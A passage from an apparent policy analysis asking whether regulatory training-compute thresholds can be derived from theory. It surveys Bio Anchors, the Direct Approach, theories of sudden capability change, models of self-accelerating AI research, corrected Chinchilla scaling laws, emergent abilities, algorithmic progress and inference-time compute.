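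*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that Alexander is still too generous to Bio Anchors, because developers have also learned to get better answers by letting models reason for longer when people use them. It cites Epoch AI's estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, GPT-4.5 more than 10^26, and its successor GPT-5 only about 5 × 10^25. A commenter objects that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring people, so it can't replace larger training runs for long. That may be true of most work, but a user with one dangerous question might well pay for the extra reasoning.

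Developers have tested the lifetime anchor by training models with more compute than it specifies. GPT-3 used less than 10^24 FLOP and GPT-4 used 2×10^25. GPT-4 was much more capable, but nobody has identified anything that changed at 10^24 itself. Alexander noted in February 2026 that models could do tasks that take people hours and would soon do tasks that take a full day. They have since passed that point, and economic growth is still nowhere near 30%. The higher anchors remain untested, since 10^31 FLOP is about a hundred thousand times the compute of GPT-4.5.

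### Text that passes for a person's

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) proposes the Direct Approach, as Barnett calls it, which doesn't rely on biology. It estimates how much training compute a language model needs before an expert can't tell its writing from a person's. If nobody can distinguish a model's scientific papers from real ones, including whether the results are sound, then the model must be able to do everything that writing such papers requires.

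The calculation starts from a scaling law, a fitted formula for the model's average error L in predicting the next token:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. In the 2022 Chinchilla study, DeepMind researchers fitted the other five numbers to the results of training runs. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data because human writing is partly unpredictable. The remainder, L − E, is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of real text.

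It also determines how long the model can avoid detection. Imagine an ideal judge who knows how likely each next token is, both from a person and from the model. Each token changes the judge's odds, and the logarithm of the odds moves towards the right answer by L − E on average. To be 90% confident, the judge needs odds of 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. One verdict in ten will be wrong, which brings the average evidence at the moment of decision down to about 1.8. The model's text therefore passes as human for about

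k = 1.8 × s / (L − E) tokens.

Here s is the "slowdown", the number of times more text a real expert needs than the ideal judge. (The derivation treats language as a process whose statistics stay constant over long stretches. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that this is only approximately true.)

With the published constants and a slowdown of 50, text from a model like Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, passes for about 350 tokens, or a few paragraphs. Under the scaling law, L − E scales as compute to the power −0.15 when the developer balances model size and data optimally, so making the text pass for ten times as long takes about three million times the compute. Matching the length of a scientific paper, perhaps 10,000 tokens, would therefore take about 10^33 FLOP.

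This is in the middle of Barnett's own estimate. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* (Barnett, 2023) gives a central range of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP and a reasonable hard upper bound of 10^40 FLOP, using 2022 algorithms. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) uses the same method and estimates that a GPT that writes human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of world economic output.

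The figure is an upper bound because a model can be competent without resembling a person. A Go program, for example, can beat every human player with moves no human would choose. A model that copies scientists perfectly has to copy their turns of phrase and habitual errors as well as their reasoning, so much of the compute would go into details irrelevant to science. Nuño Sempere's *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) adds that the bound holds only if the scaling law continues to hold far beyond the range of the data.

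The bound is also very sensitive to its inputs. Lowering the slowdown from 50 to 10 raises the bound from 10^33 to about 5 × 10^37, and nobody has measured the slowdown properly. Barnett and Besiroglu's ranges run from about 10 to 290 for the slowdown and from about 3,000 to 140,000 tokens for the length a transformative model must sustain. Going from the most favourable ends of both ranges to the least favourable changes the bound by about twenty orders of magnitude, which is roughly the width Barnett had criticized in Cotra's estimate.

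The fitted constants matter just as much. *Now this is forecasting*, an explanation of the method on LessWrong, notes that Epoch's team tried to replicate the Chinchilla law that the method depends on. Their new fit to the same experiments changed the exponents only modestly, with the larger change in β, from 0.28 to 0.37. The new constants lower the result of the calculation above from 10^33 to about 6 × 10^30 FLOP, roughly two hundred times less. A legislature that had adopted the first number would have had to explain why it fell when neither the models nor the algorithms had changed.

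Average error is also a problematic measure because, as a commenter on Barnett's post pointed out, the formula accounts for the number of tokens but not their quality. Once developers have used all the scientific papers they can find, training on more web text may keep lowering the average error without making the model better at science.

Even if its constants were known exactly, the Direct Approach would not give a critical amount of compute. No point on its curve is special, because L approaches E but never reaches it. The number comes from deciding that a model should pass as a human writer over the length of a scientific paper, and a model that passes for 9,000 tokens is much like one that passes for 11,000. The threshold is therefore a conventional point on an empirical curve.

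### Theories that predict a jump

Some theories of learning contain a point where behaviour changes suddenly, as water does when it freezes. In the best-developed of these theories, the structure of the training data determines where this change occurs.

One attempt borrows from percolation, the branch of physics that studies how connected paths let a liquid through a porous material. Ekdeep Singh Lubana, Hidenori Tanaka and colleagues applied it in 2024 to models learning an artificial language that describes things and their properties. Each thing and each property can be drawn as a dot, with a line joining two dots if the training data show that the thing has the property. When there are few lines, the dots form many small, separate groups, and the model can only repeat pairs it has seen. Once enough lines are added, most of the dots join into one network, and the model has a basis for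 inferring pairs it has never seen.

The critical number of lines takes only a few steps to find. Let there be n things and m properties, and let p be the chance that any given pair has a line. Starting from one thing, a line leads to about pm properties, and each of those leads to about pn other things. Two steps therefore multiply the number of things reached by p^2 nm. If that is less than 1, the chain dies out; if it is more than 1, it spreads through the network. The change comes at

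p = 1/√(nm), or √(nm) lines in all.

With a thousand things and a thousand properties, the threshold is about a thousand lines out of a million possible pairs. This threshold is fully derived. It marks a real change in kind, and it needs no constant fitted to the behaviour of models. But the numbers of things and properties, n and m, are known only because the experimenters invented the language. Ordinary text contains a huge number of overlapping networks of this kind, and nobody can count the things and properties in them.

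Another theory concerns data built in layers, as sentences are made of phrases and phrases of words. Francesco Cagnetta, Matthieu Wyart and colleagues studied artificial data with L levels, in which every element can be written in m interchangeable ways at the level below. A deep network needs about c × m^L examples to learn to sort such data into c categories. With ten categories and ten versions of each element, it needs about 10,000 examples for three levels and 100,000 for four. The network has to detect that different versions of an element go with the same category, and with too few examples, chance variation hides this pattern.

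The quantization model, which Eric Michaud, Max Tegmark and colleagues proposed in 2023, tries to explain how sudden changes can add up to a smooth curve. It assumes that a model's ability consists of many separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most often used skills first. Suppose the k-th most common skill is useful for a fraction of the text proportional to k^-(1+a). After learning n skills, the model still makes errors wherever it needs one of the others, and adding up their frequencies gives a total proportional to n^-a. If every skill takes the same number of parameters, the error falls smoothly as a power of model size, just as the scaling laws find. If data are the constraint, a skill appears once the model has seen it some fixed number of times, so

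examples needed = required sightings / frequency of the skill.

On this account, there may well be a critical point for a dangerous skill, but it differs for each skill. If a skill appears in one passage in a billion and a model learns it after a thousand examples, the model needs 10^12 passages. A developer who makes such passages ten times as common reduces that to 10^11, without changing the model or the total amount of text. This violates the fourth condition for a derived limit, that ingenuity can't change the number, because the developer can change it by choosing the training data.

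In all these theories, moreover, the critical quantity is primarily data, or in one version of the quantization model the number of parameters. None of them gives it in FLOP. Since training compute is about six times parameters times tokens, the same critical amount of data corresponds to very different totals:

10^12 tokens with one billion parameters take 6 × 10^21 FLOP.
10^12 tokens with 100 billion parameters take 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

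Deriving a critical amount of compute would also require knowing the size of the smallest model that can learn the skill, and that size depends on the model's design.

Other theorists have tried to derive the scaling laws themselves, which would remove one weakness of the Direct Approach. Cagnetta, Wyart and colleagues have worked on the case in which data are the constraint. Words in a text influence each other less the further apart they are, and suppose that this correlation falls with distance d as d^-b. In a sample of D tokens, random noise is about D^(-1/2), so a model can only detect correlations out to the distance where the two are equal, which is D^(1/2b). Suppose too that using a context of length d leaves an avoidable error of d^-g. Then the error falls with the amount of data as

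D^(-g/2b).

Researchers can measure b by counting words in the text, before anyone trains a model. They can't measure g this way because long passages almost never repeat, so they estimate it from the errors that trained language models make with contexts of different lengths. The theory therefore only partly meets the first condition, that the constants be known independently, but it still resembles the physics of white dwarfs more than any other part of machine-learning theory does.

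But a derived exponent still does not give a threshold. In a formula such as D^(-0.1), ten times the data lowers the error by the same proportion everywhere on the curve, so no value of D is special. Chandrasekhar's limit lies where two power laws cross. In theories of learning, the falling error is a good candidate for one of the two curves. The other would have to be something that grows with compute at a different rate and turns a small improvement into a danger, and so far nobody has derived one.

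### When research feeds itself

Economic models of AI research come closest to describing a pair of opposed effects. Better algorithms let the same chips do more research, which speeds up the next improvement. But researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each improvement takes more work than the last. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth put this in terms of a single number in 2025. Let r be the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. After efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so work gets done twice as fast. To double efficiency again, the total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes

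2^(1/r) / 2

times as long as the one before. At r = 1 this equals 1, and progress continues at a steady exponential rate. Above 1, every doubling is faster than the last.

| r | Time per doubling, relative to the one before | If the first takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 12, 24, 48 months |
| 1 | 1.00 | 12, 12, 12 months |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 12, 10.4, 9.1 months |
| 2.5 | 0.66 | 12, 7.9, 5.2 months |

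Taken literally, the last row implies infinitely many doublings in under three years, so the model must stop applying before then. Roberts makes this point about self-improvement in general, arguing that limits on money and hardware would end the cycle long before the laws of physics did.

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, state the condition more generally. If ability I grows at a rate of at least a × I^p with p above 1, it becomes infinite within a time of at most

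I_0^(1−p) / (a(p − 1)),

where I_0 is the starting level. If growth is no faster than that with p equal to 1 or less, it never does. Their condition agrees with Davidson and Eth's, since in the model above efficiency grows with p = 2 − 1/r, which passes 1 exactly when r does. They also show that firm caps on power, cooling or data transfer can rule out runaway growth whatever the other numbers are.

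The value of r is hard to estimate. Davidson and Eth thought a value above 1 plausible but far from certain. An earlier model of Davidson's used 1.25. The commenter on Barnett's post who ran that model with training requirements of 10^30 and 10^35 FLOP got dates for transformative AI between 2029 and 2044. The same commenter thought 2.5 fitted the data better, which moved the range to between 2027 and 2033. All such values come from the history of human research, and nobody knows whether AI researchers would have the same returns.

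Acceleration also depends on whether researchers or chips limit progress. Testing an idea in machine learning often means training a model, and doubling the number of AI researchers doesn't double the chips available for their experiments. Suppose that doubling the researchers speeds up the work only by a factor of 2^q, with q less than 1. The condition for acceleration then becomes q × r > 1. If q is 0.7, an r of 1.25 gives 0.875 and progress slows down, while an r of 2.5 gives 1.75 and progress still speeds up. People who agree on how fast algorithms have improved can therefore disagree about whether a runaway is possible if they assume different values of q.

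Jafari and colleagues hope to settle the matter by measurement, plotting how fast ability grows against the level it has reached. They list the choice of an ability scale as a limitation, and it is a serious one. A steady gain of ten points a year on one test is exponential growth on another if every ten points on the first correspond to a doubling of the score on the second. The scale they propose measures how close a model's errors are to the lowest possible, so scores on it have an upper limit. On that scale, a runaway could only mean that the speed of improvement became infinite.

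Despite these difficulties, r = 1 is a real critical value. Two opposed effects balance there, and growth below it differs in kind from growth above it. But r is a ratio with no units, and the argument that r = 1 is critical works equally well for a thousand chips or a billion. Nuclear engineers use a similar quantity, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. A chain reaction sustains itself when this number reaches 1, but converting that condition into kilograms of uranium requires knowing the metal's purity, density and shape.

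The equivalent step for AI requires knowing the algorithms. The feedback starts only when models are good enough to do the research, so a threshold in FLOP would have to be the compute that trains such a model. Suppose, purely for illustration, that this would have taken 10^28 FLOP with the methods of 2023. If efficiency triples every year, as in Alexander's figures, the requirement is

The critical amount of compute would be 10^28 FLOP with the methods of 2023, 4 × 10^26 FLOP with the methods of 2026, and 4 × 10^25 FLOP with the methods of 2028.

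A legislature would have to choose one of these years, and its threshold would be out of date by the next. If r is above 1, the threshold would go out of date faster once the feedback began, because the models' own research would lower the compute needed to train their successors.

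## Controlled experiments on compute, algorithms and ability

A new model usually differs from the last one in compute, data and training method all at once, so comparing the two doesn't show how much each factor contributed. Researchers who train their own models can change one factor at a time. Some have kept the method the same and varied the compute to see whether ability jumps at any point. Others have kept the target level of ability the same and changed the method to see how much compute a better method saves. Nearly all of these experiments use far less compute than the European or American thresholds, because nobody can afford to train hundreds of models at 10^25 FLOP.

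### How error falls with compute

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the network design behind most current language models. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their training data from 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. They measured the loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token, in nats. A loss of 1 nat means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 2 nats means about 14%.

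The proportions of the network hardly mattered. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, and the loss changed by only a few percent as long as the number of parameters stayed the same. Compute mattered a great deal. With well-chosen model sizes, the loss followed

L = (C_0 / C)^0.050,

where C is training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the loss by 10^(-0.05), or 0.89, and this held over eight orders of magnitude.

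C_0, about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, is the amount of compute at which the formula gives a loss of exactly 1 nat per token. It does not mark a critical amount of compute. Cutting the same text into longer tokens would change it, which is why Kaplan and colleagues say that their constants of this type have no fundamental meaning.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the Chinchilla study, varied model size and data separately. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one set of runs they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and spent each budget on models of many different sizes. For every budget, a middling size gave the lowest loss. Smaller models had too little capacity, and larger ones used up the budget before they had seen enough text. The formula they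 fitted to all the runs was

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28,

with N parameters and D tokens, as in the Direct Approach. The part above the unavoidable 1.69 is called the reducible loss.

Compute, C, is about 6ND. For a given amount of compute, the loss is lowest when N grows as C^0.45 and D as C^0.55. Then N^0.34 and D^0.28 both grow as C^0.154, so the whole reducible loss falls as C^(-0.154). A tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 10^(-0.154), or 0.70.

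These are the constants that Epoch AI's researchers later corrected. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and found that the formula fitted them badly. It also recommended about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained their own flagship model on 20. Their fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the study's lead authors confirmed, and rounding the exponents for publication had made the fit worse. The corrected formula is

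L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366,

and its reducible part falls by 34% for each tenfold increase instead of 30%. The two versions give these losses for models with the best balance of size and data:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss, published formula | Total loss, published formula | Total loss, corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0.45 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 10^23 | 0.32 | 2.01 | 2.03 |
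| 10^24 | 0.22 | 1.91 | 1.96 |
| 10^25 | 0.16 | 1.85 | 1.91 |
| 10^26 | 0.11 | 1.80 | 1.88 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the remaining reducible loss, whether from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP or from 10^25 to 10^26. The formula therefore gives a particular amount of compute only for a loss that somebody has chosen, and even that amount is uncertain. The published formula reaches a loss of 1.85 at about 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the corrected one at about 4 × 10^27, although the two agree almost perfectly at 10^22, close to the scale of the training runs used to fit them.

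Compute alone does not determine the loss either. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues then used a similar amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which was a quarter of the size, on almost five times as much text. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests and scored more than 7 points higher on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Under the published formula, a model with a good balance of size and training data could have matched Gopher's loss with about a quarter of Gopher's compute. Under the corrected formula, it would have needed about half.

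### Two curves that seemed to cross

Chandrasekhar's limit exists because two power laws cross, and Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their own would cross as well. They recommended spending extra compute (C) mainly on larger models, so the amount of training text (D) would grow only as C^0.26. When text was the constraint, the loss fell as D^(-0.095), so that much text would let the loss fall only as about C^(-0.025). But their compute law had the loss falling as C^(-0.050). The two curves would meet at about 9 × 10^23 FLOP and a trillion parameters. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that language models would reach their maximum performance around there, having extracted all the reliable information in text.

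This is the closest machine learning has come to Chandrasekhar's construction, and it would have given a critical amount of compute in FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues warned that the figure could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The curves are so nearly parallel that a 6% error in the height of one moves the crossing tenfold. In a white dwarf, the two curves cross at a much wider angle, so a 6% error would move the limit by only 9%. Physicists also know the exponents of the white dwarf's curves exactly, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had to measure theirs.

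One of the measured exponents was badly wrong because Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule for every model. The learning rate sets how large each correction to the parameters is, and it should shrink towards the end of a run. The schedule was made for long runs, so shorter runs performed worse than they could have, which distorted the estimate of how to divide compute between model size and data. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run and found that size and data should grow equally, with data growing as about C^0.5. The lowest loss the data allow would then fall as C^(-0.0475), which is almost parallel to C^(-0.050), and the predicted crossing moves far beyond any planned training run. Developers have since trained models with more than a hundred times 9 × 10^23 FLOP, and the models kept improving.

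### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Kaplan and colleagues also pointed out that a smooth fall in loss can hide abrupt changes in what models can do. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of apparent examples. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph, scores stay at the level of guessing over several orders of magnitude of compute and then rise steeply. They list the compute at which each ability appeared:

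| Task | Models | Compute at which scores rose above chance (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU exam questions | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Answering truthfully where people often err | Gopher | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 |

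These amounts vary between families of models, so they are not critical amounts in the physicist's sense, which is what a legislature would need. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models rose above chance at 2 × 10^22 FLOP and Google's LaMDA models at 10^23. The figures also depend on which models existed. On the word-meaning task, a PaLM model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP failed and the next larger one, with 2.5 × 10^24, succeeded, so the change could have come anywhere in between. Wei and colleagues don't claim that any ability requires a specific scale, and they expect better data to lower the figures. For instance, they report that training on written instructions helped only models of about 10^23 FLOP, but soon afterwards another group got the same benefit in much smaller models of a different design.

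Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and the scorer gives one point if all five digits are right and none otherwise. If p is the chance of getting each digit right, and the digits are independent, the expected score is p^5:

When p rises through 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the score rises through 3%, 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%.

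The model improves by the same amount at each step, but the score seems to rise sharply near the end. With only a few test questions, the weakest models would probably score zero, which makes the rise look even sharper.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on how they are measured, using GPT-3 models that multiplied 2-digit numbers and added 4-digit ones. When they counted wrong digits instead of marking whole answers, the same outputs showed steady improvement as the models grew. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough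 score.

Regulators are sometimes right to use all-or-nothing scoring. If an attack needs fifty correct steps in a row and the attacker can't repair mistakes, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in 0.5% of attempts, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 61%. That increase matters to the victim even if accuracy on each step improved smoothly. But the accuracy at which success rises sharply depends on the length of the attack, so each dangerous task would have its own threshold, and a model that can notice and correct its mistakes would reach it sooner.

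Some jumps also seem to remain when the scoring changes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, mentions modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table and translation from French as examples. It also criticizes the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps, which divides the total improvement by the size of a typical step. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get a value of 8.5, too low to count as emergence, although most people would call the last step a jump.

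### Loss as the better predictor

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, asked whether a model's abilities track the compute used to train it. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, and tested them on twelve benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on varying amounts of data. All the models used the same architecture, tokenizer and mixture of English and Chinese text.

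Du and colleagues plotted test scores against loss and found that models of different sizes fell on a single curve. A small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a large one trained briefly if their losses were equal. On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which consist of exam questions and mathematical word problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain this bend for the exam questions, because it remained when Du and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong marking with the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

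This is the best evidence so far for a threshold in ability, but it is a threshold in loss, and the same loss can take very different amounts of compute. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives an idea of the spread, if one pretends that its losses are on the same scale as those of Du and colleagues. To reach a loss of 2.2:

A model with 1 billion parameters needs about 26 trillion tokens, or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. A 6-billion-parameter model needs about 110 billion tokens, or 4 × 10^21 FLOP, and a 32-billion-parameter model needs about 40 billion tokens, or 8 × 10^21 FLOP.

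A model with fewer than about 800 million parameters would never reach it. The first two differ in compute by a factor of forty, even though they use the same training method.

The figure of 2.2 isn't a constant of nature either, because loss depends on the training text and the tokens. Du and colleagues note that one therefore can't compare values between models trained on different data. Adding more mathematics to the training data would presumably make a model better at word problems before its average loss fell very far. At the bend, scores only begin to rise gradually from the level of guessing. Still, when the data stay the same, loss predicts scores better than compute does, so some people propose limiting loss instead.

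Models of the same size, trained on the same data, can acquire an ability at different points in training. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of small open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They compared five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs per size with different random starting values. One test was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. At the smaller sizes, some runs learned to do this early, some late and some never. At the two largest sizes, all ten runs learned it, and larger models did so earlier on average.

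In each run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply. Because this probability is a continuous measure, the scoring can't have produced the jump here either. Baherwani and colleagues traced it to attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a transformer uses for its next prediction. These heads spread their attention almost evenly before the jump, but afterwards some focused on the previous token or the token to copy. When the researchers transplanted these later attention patterns into the version of the model saved just before the jump, most of the ability appeared immediately. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at the same point in training.

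Jumps in single skills are therefore real, at least in small models, as the quantization model assumes. But the critical amount of compute for such a skill would have to be stated as a range of probabilities, because two developers whose training runs differed only in their random starting values could gain the skill after different amounts of compute. The amount would also depend on the training method. In an artificial task, Baherwani and colleagues steered a model's attention towards the right pattern, and it almost immediately learned a skill that otherwise took long training.

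Forecasting whole benchmarks is easier. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds that a simple law can predict benchmark accuracy directly from training FLOP, without first predicting loss. But *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that across 66 tasks, some scores rise steadily with scale, others level off and a few get worse, so no single formula fits them all. A neural network trained on the histories of earlier models predicted accuracy with an average error of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-shaped curve.

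This work could help a developer predict an ability before it appears, which weakens the case for treating emergence as wholly unpredictable. But it gives no general conversion from FLOP to ability. The forecasts extrapolate from results with known training methods, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that later training, such as tuning a model on instructions or people's preferences, can change scores substantially without any change in pretraining compute.

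### Better methods with the same compute

Most estimates of algorithmic progress come from comparing published models, and one of the best known is that methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where this gain came from. They ran ablation experiments, in which they replaced one component of a small modern transformer at a time with its older equivalent and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

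They tested changes to the activation function (how an artificial neuron responds to its input), how the model tracks word order, the normalization that keeps numbers in the network within a manageable range, the learning-rate schedule, and the optimizer that adjusts the parameters. Most of these improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and changing the learning-rate schedule made almost no difference. If the separate gains had multiplied, all the tested changes since the older LSTM design would have improved efficiency by a factor of 21.7, but a model that combined them was only 7.9 times as efficient. Even with generous allowances for better data and other improvements they didn't test, the total gain at small scale was under a factor of 100, far below 22,000.

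The rest seems to come from changes whose benefit grows with scale, above all the move from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward, while a transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. To bring the loss down to 5.3, an LSTM needed 7.9 times the compute of a transformer. To bring it down to 4.4, it needed 29 times. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate the trend to the budgets of 2023, which they put at about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP for a typical notable model:

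| Change | Estimated gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 times |
| Balancing size and data as in the Chinchilla study | 3.7 times |
| All the changes whose benefit does not depend on scale | 2.6 times |
| Together | about 3,360 times |

This leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which might come from better data or from many small improvements.

The extrapolation is long, since the transformers in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and the result is sensitive to small errors in the LSTM's exponent. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that old methods may look worse than they are because few people still know how to tune them. For example, an older optimizer long seemed unsuited to transformers until researchers found settings that nearly closed the gap. But the direction of the result is plausible, since the transformers' advantage already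 grew within the range they measured.

### Why no single factor converts old compute into new

Suppose the reducible loss falls as C^(-a) with an old method and as C^(-b) with a new one. If a and b are equal, the new method needs a fixed fraction of the old compute at every scale, and one number describes the gain. If b is larger, the old compute needed to match a new run grows as the new compute raised to the power b/a, so the gain increases with scale. Here is an invented case in which b is a third larger than a:

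An old run of 10^18 FLOP is equivalent to a new run of 10^17, a tenfold gain. The gain is 100-fold for an old run of 10^22 FLOP, which is equivalent to a new run of 10^20, and 1,000-fold for an old run of 10^26 FLOP, which is equivalent to a new run of 10^23.

A legislature that wanted to adjust a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for this new method might ask researchers to measure the gain. The researchers could afford to do so at 10^18 FLOP, where they would find a factor of 10, and the legislature would lower its threshold to 10^25. The correct threshold would be 10^23, because the gain at the larger scale is a factor of 1,000. Measuring it there would require training a very large model with an obsolete method, which nobody has a reason to pay for.

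Another problem with effective compute is that it depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design, a transformer that activates only some of its parameters for each token. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of two when measured against ordinary transformers. Both figures are correct, and the series contains no new inventions. A law that defined its threshold in effective compute would have to name the reference method as well as the year, and two reasonable choices could give quite different results.

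### A race to the same loss

The NanoGPT speedrun is a continuous public experiment of this kind. Contestants train a language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 chips. They started from a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31.

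The contestants measured time rather than operations, so their speedup may not contradict the finding that progress at small scale has been slow. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists some of the changes, including a new optimizer and extra connections inside the network, which help the model learn more from each operation. Another change, doing part of the arithmetic in a less precise number format, lets the chips perform more operations per second. The number of operations has therefore probably fallen by a factor of less than 31. An official who estimated training compute from chip hours, as one of the European Commission's worked examples does, would miss this difference unless the estimate accounted for how many operations per second the chips actually performed. The contestants were also optimizing for a single model size and target, and METR cautions that training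 at this size probably looks very different from training models with more than 100 billion parameters.

Another track of the competition counts training steps, and contestants may change only the optimizer, the schedules, the starting values and a few other settings. This comes closer to counting operations. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI agents worked on this track for two weeks. They made about 10,000 training runs and cut the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. The runs took about 14,000 hours on H200 chips, or around 2 × 10^22 FLOP at the Commission's conversion rate for H100s. None of this would count towards the training compute of a model that later used the improved settings.

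Price comparisons mix even more causes together. Willison (2026), a programmer's weblog, quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, as saying that training a model as good as the original GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and now costs about $73. That 600-fold fall is partly due to cheaper and faster chips, so it shows how accessible a given ability has become but not how many operations it needs.

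### Distillation and time to think

Distillation can save far more compute than most of the changes in the ablations. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. But distillation requires a teacher that someone has already trained, so the first developer to reach an ability can't get there this way. A threshold set for ordinary training might therefore still cover that developer but miss those who later distil its model. DistilBERT also dates from a time when language models had much narrower uses, and an average of 97% could include a larger loss on the hardest tasks.

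Using more compute at inference can reduce the training compute needed for a skill. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* describes LaMDA models that were trained to write out their intermediate steps on a "scratchpad" when adding 8-digit numbers, and so used more operations on each answer. The scratchpad began to help at about 9 × 10^19 FLOP of training compute, in a model with 40 million parameters. GPT-3, answering directly, needed 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about 3,500 times as much, before it could add even 4- and 5-digit numbers. The comparison is imperfect because the LaMDA models were trained specifically on addition, while GPT-3 was given only a few examples. But it shows that a narrow skill may need little training compute when a model can work step by step.

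The effect on general ability is smaller. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change from conventional to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. By that estimate, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP that reasons at length would perform like a conventional one trained with 10^26, but it would need extra compute for every question.

Repeated attempts are another use of inference compute. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) treats the success rate as a function of the number of independent attempts, k. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability

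1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95% chance in 300. The user needs some way to recognise the right answer, which is easy for a program that either runs or doesn't and hard for medical advice. The curve of success probability against number of attempts has no critical point either, and when a model falls above or below a training threshold, nobody knows how many attempts its users will pay for.

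### The advantage of scale

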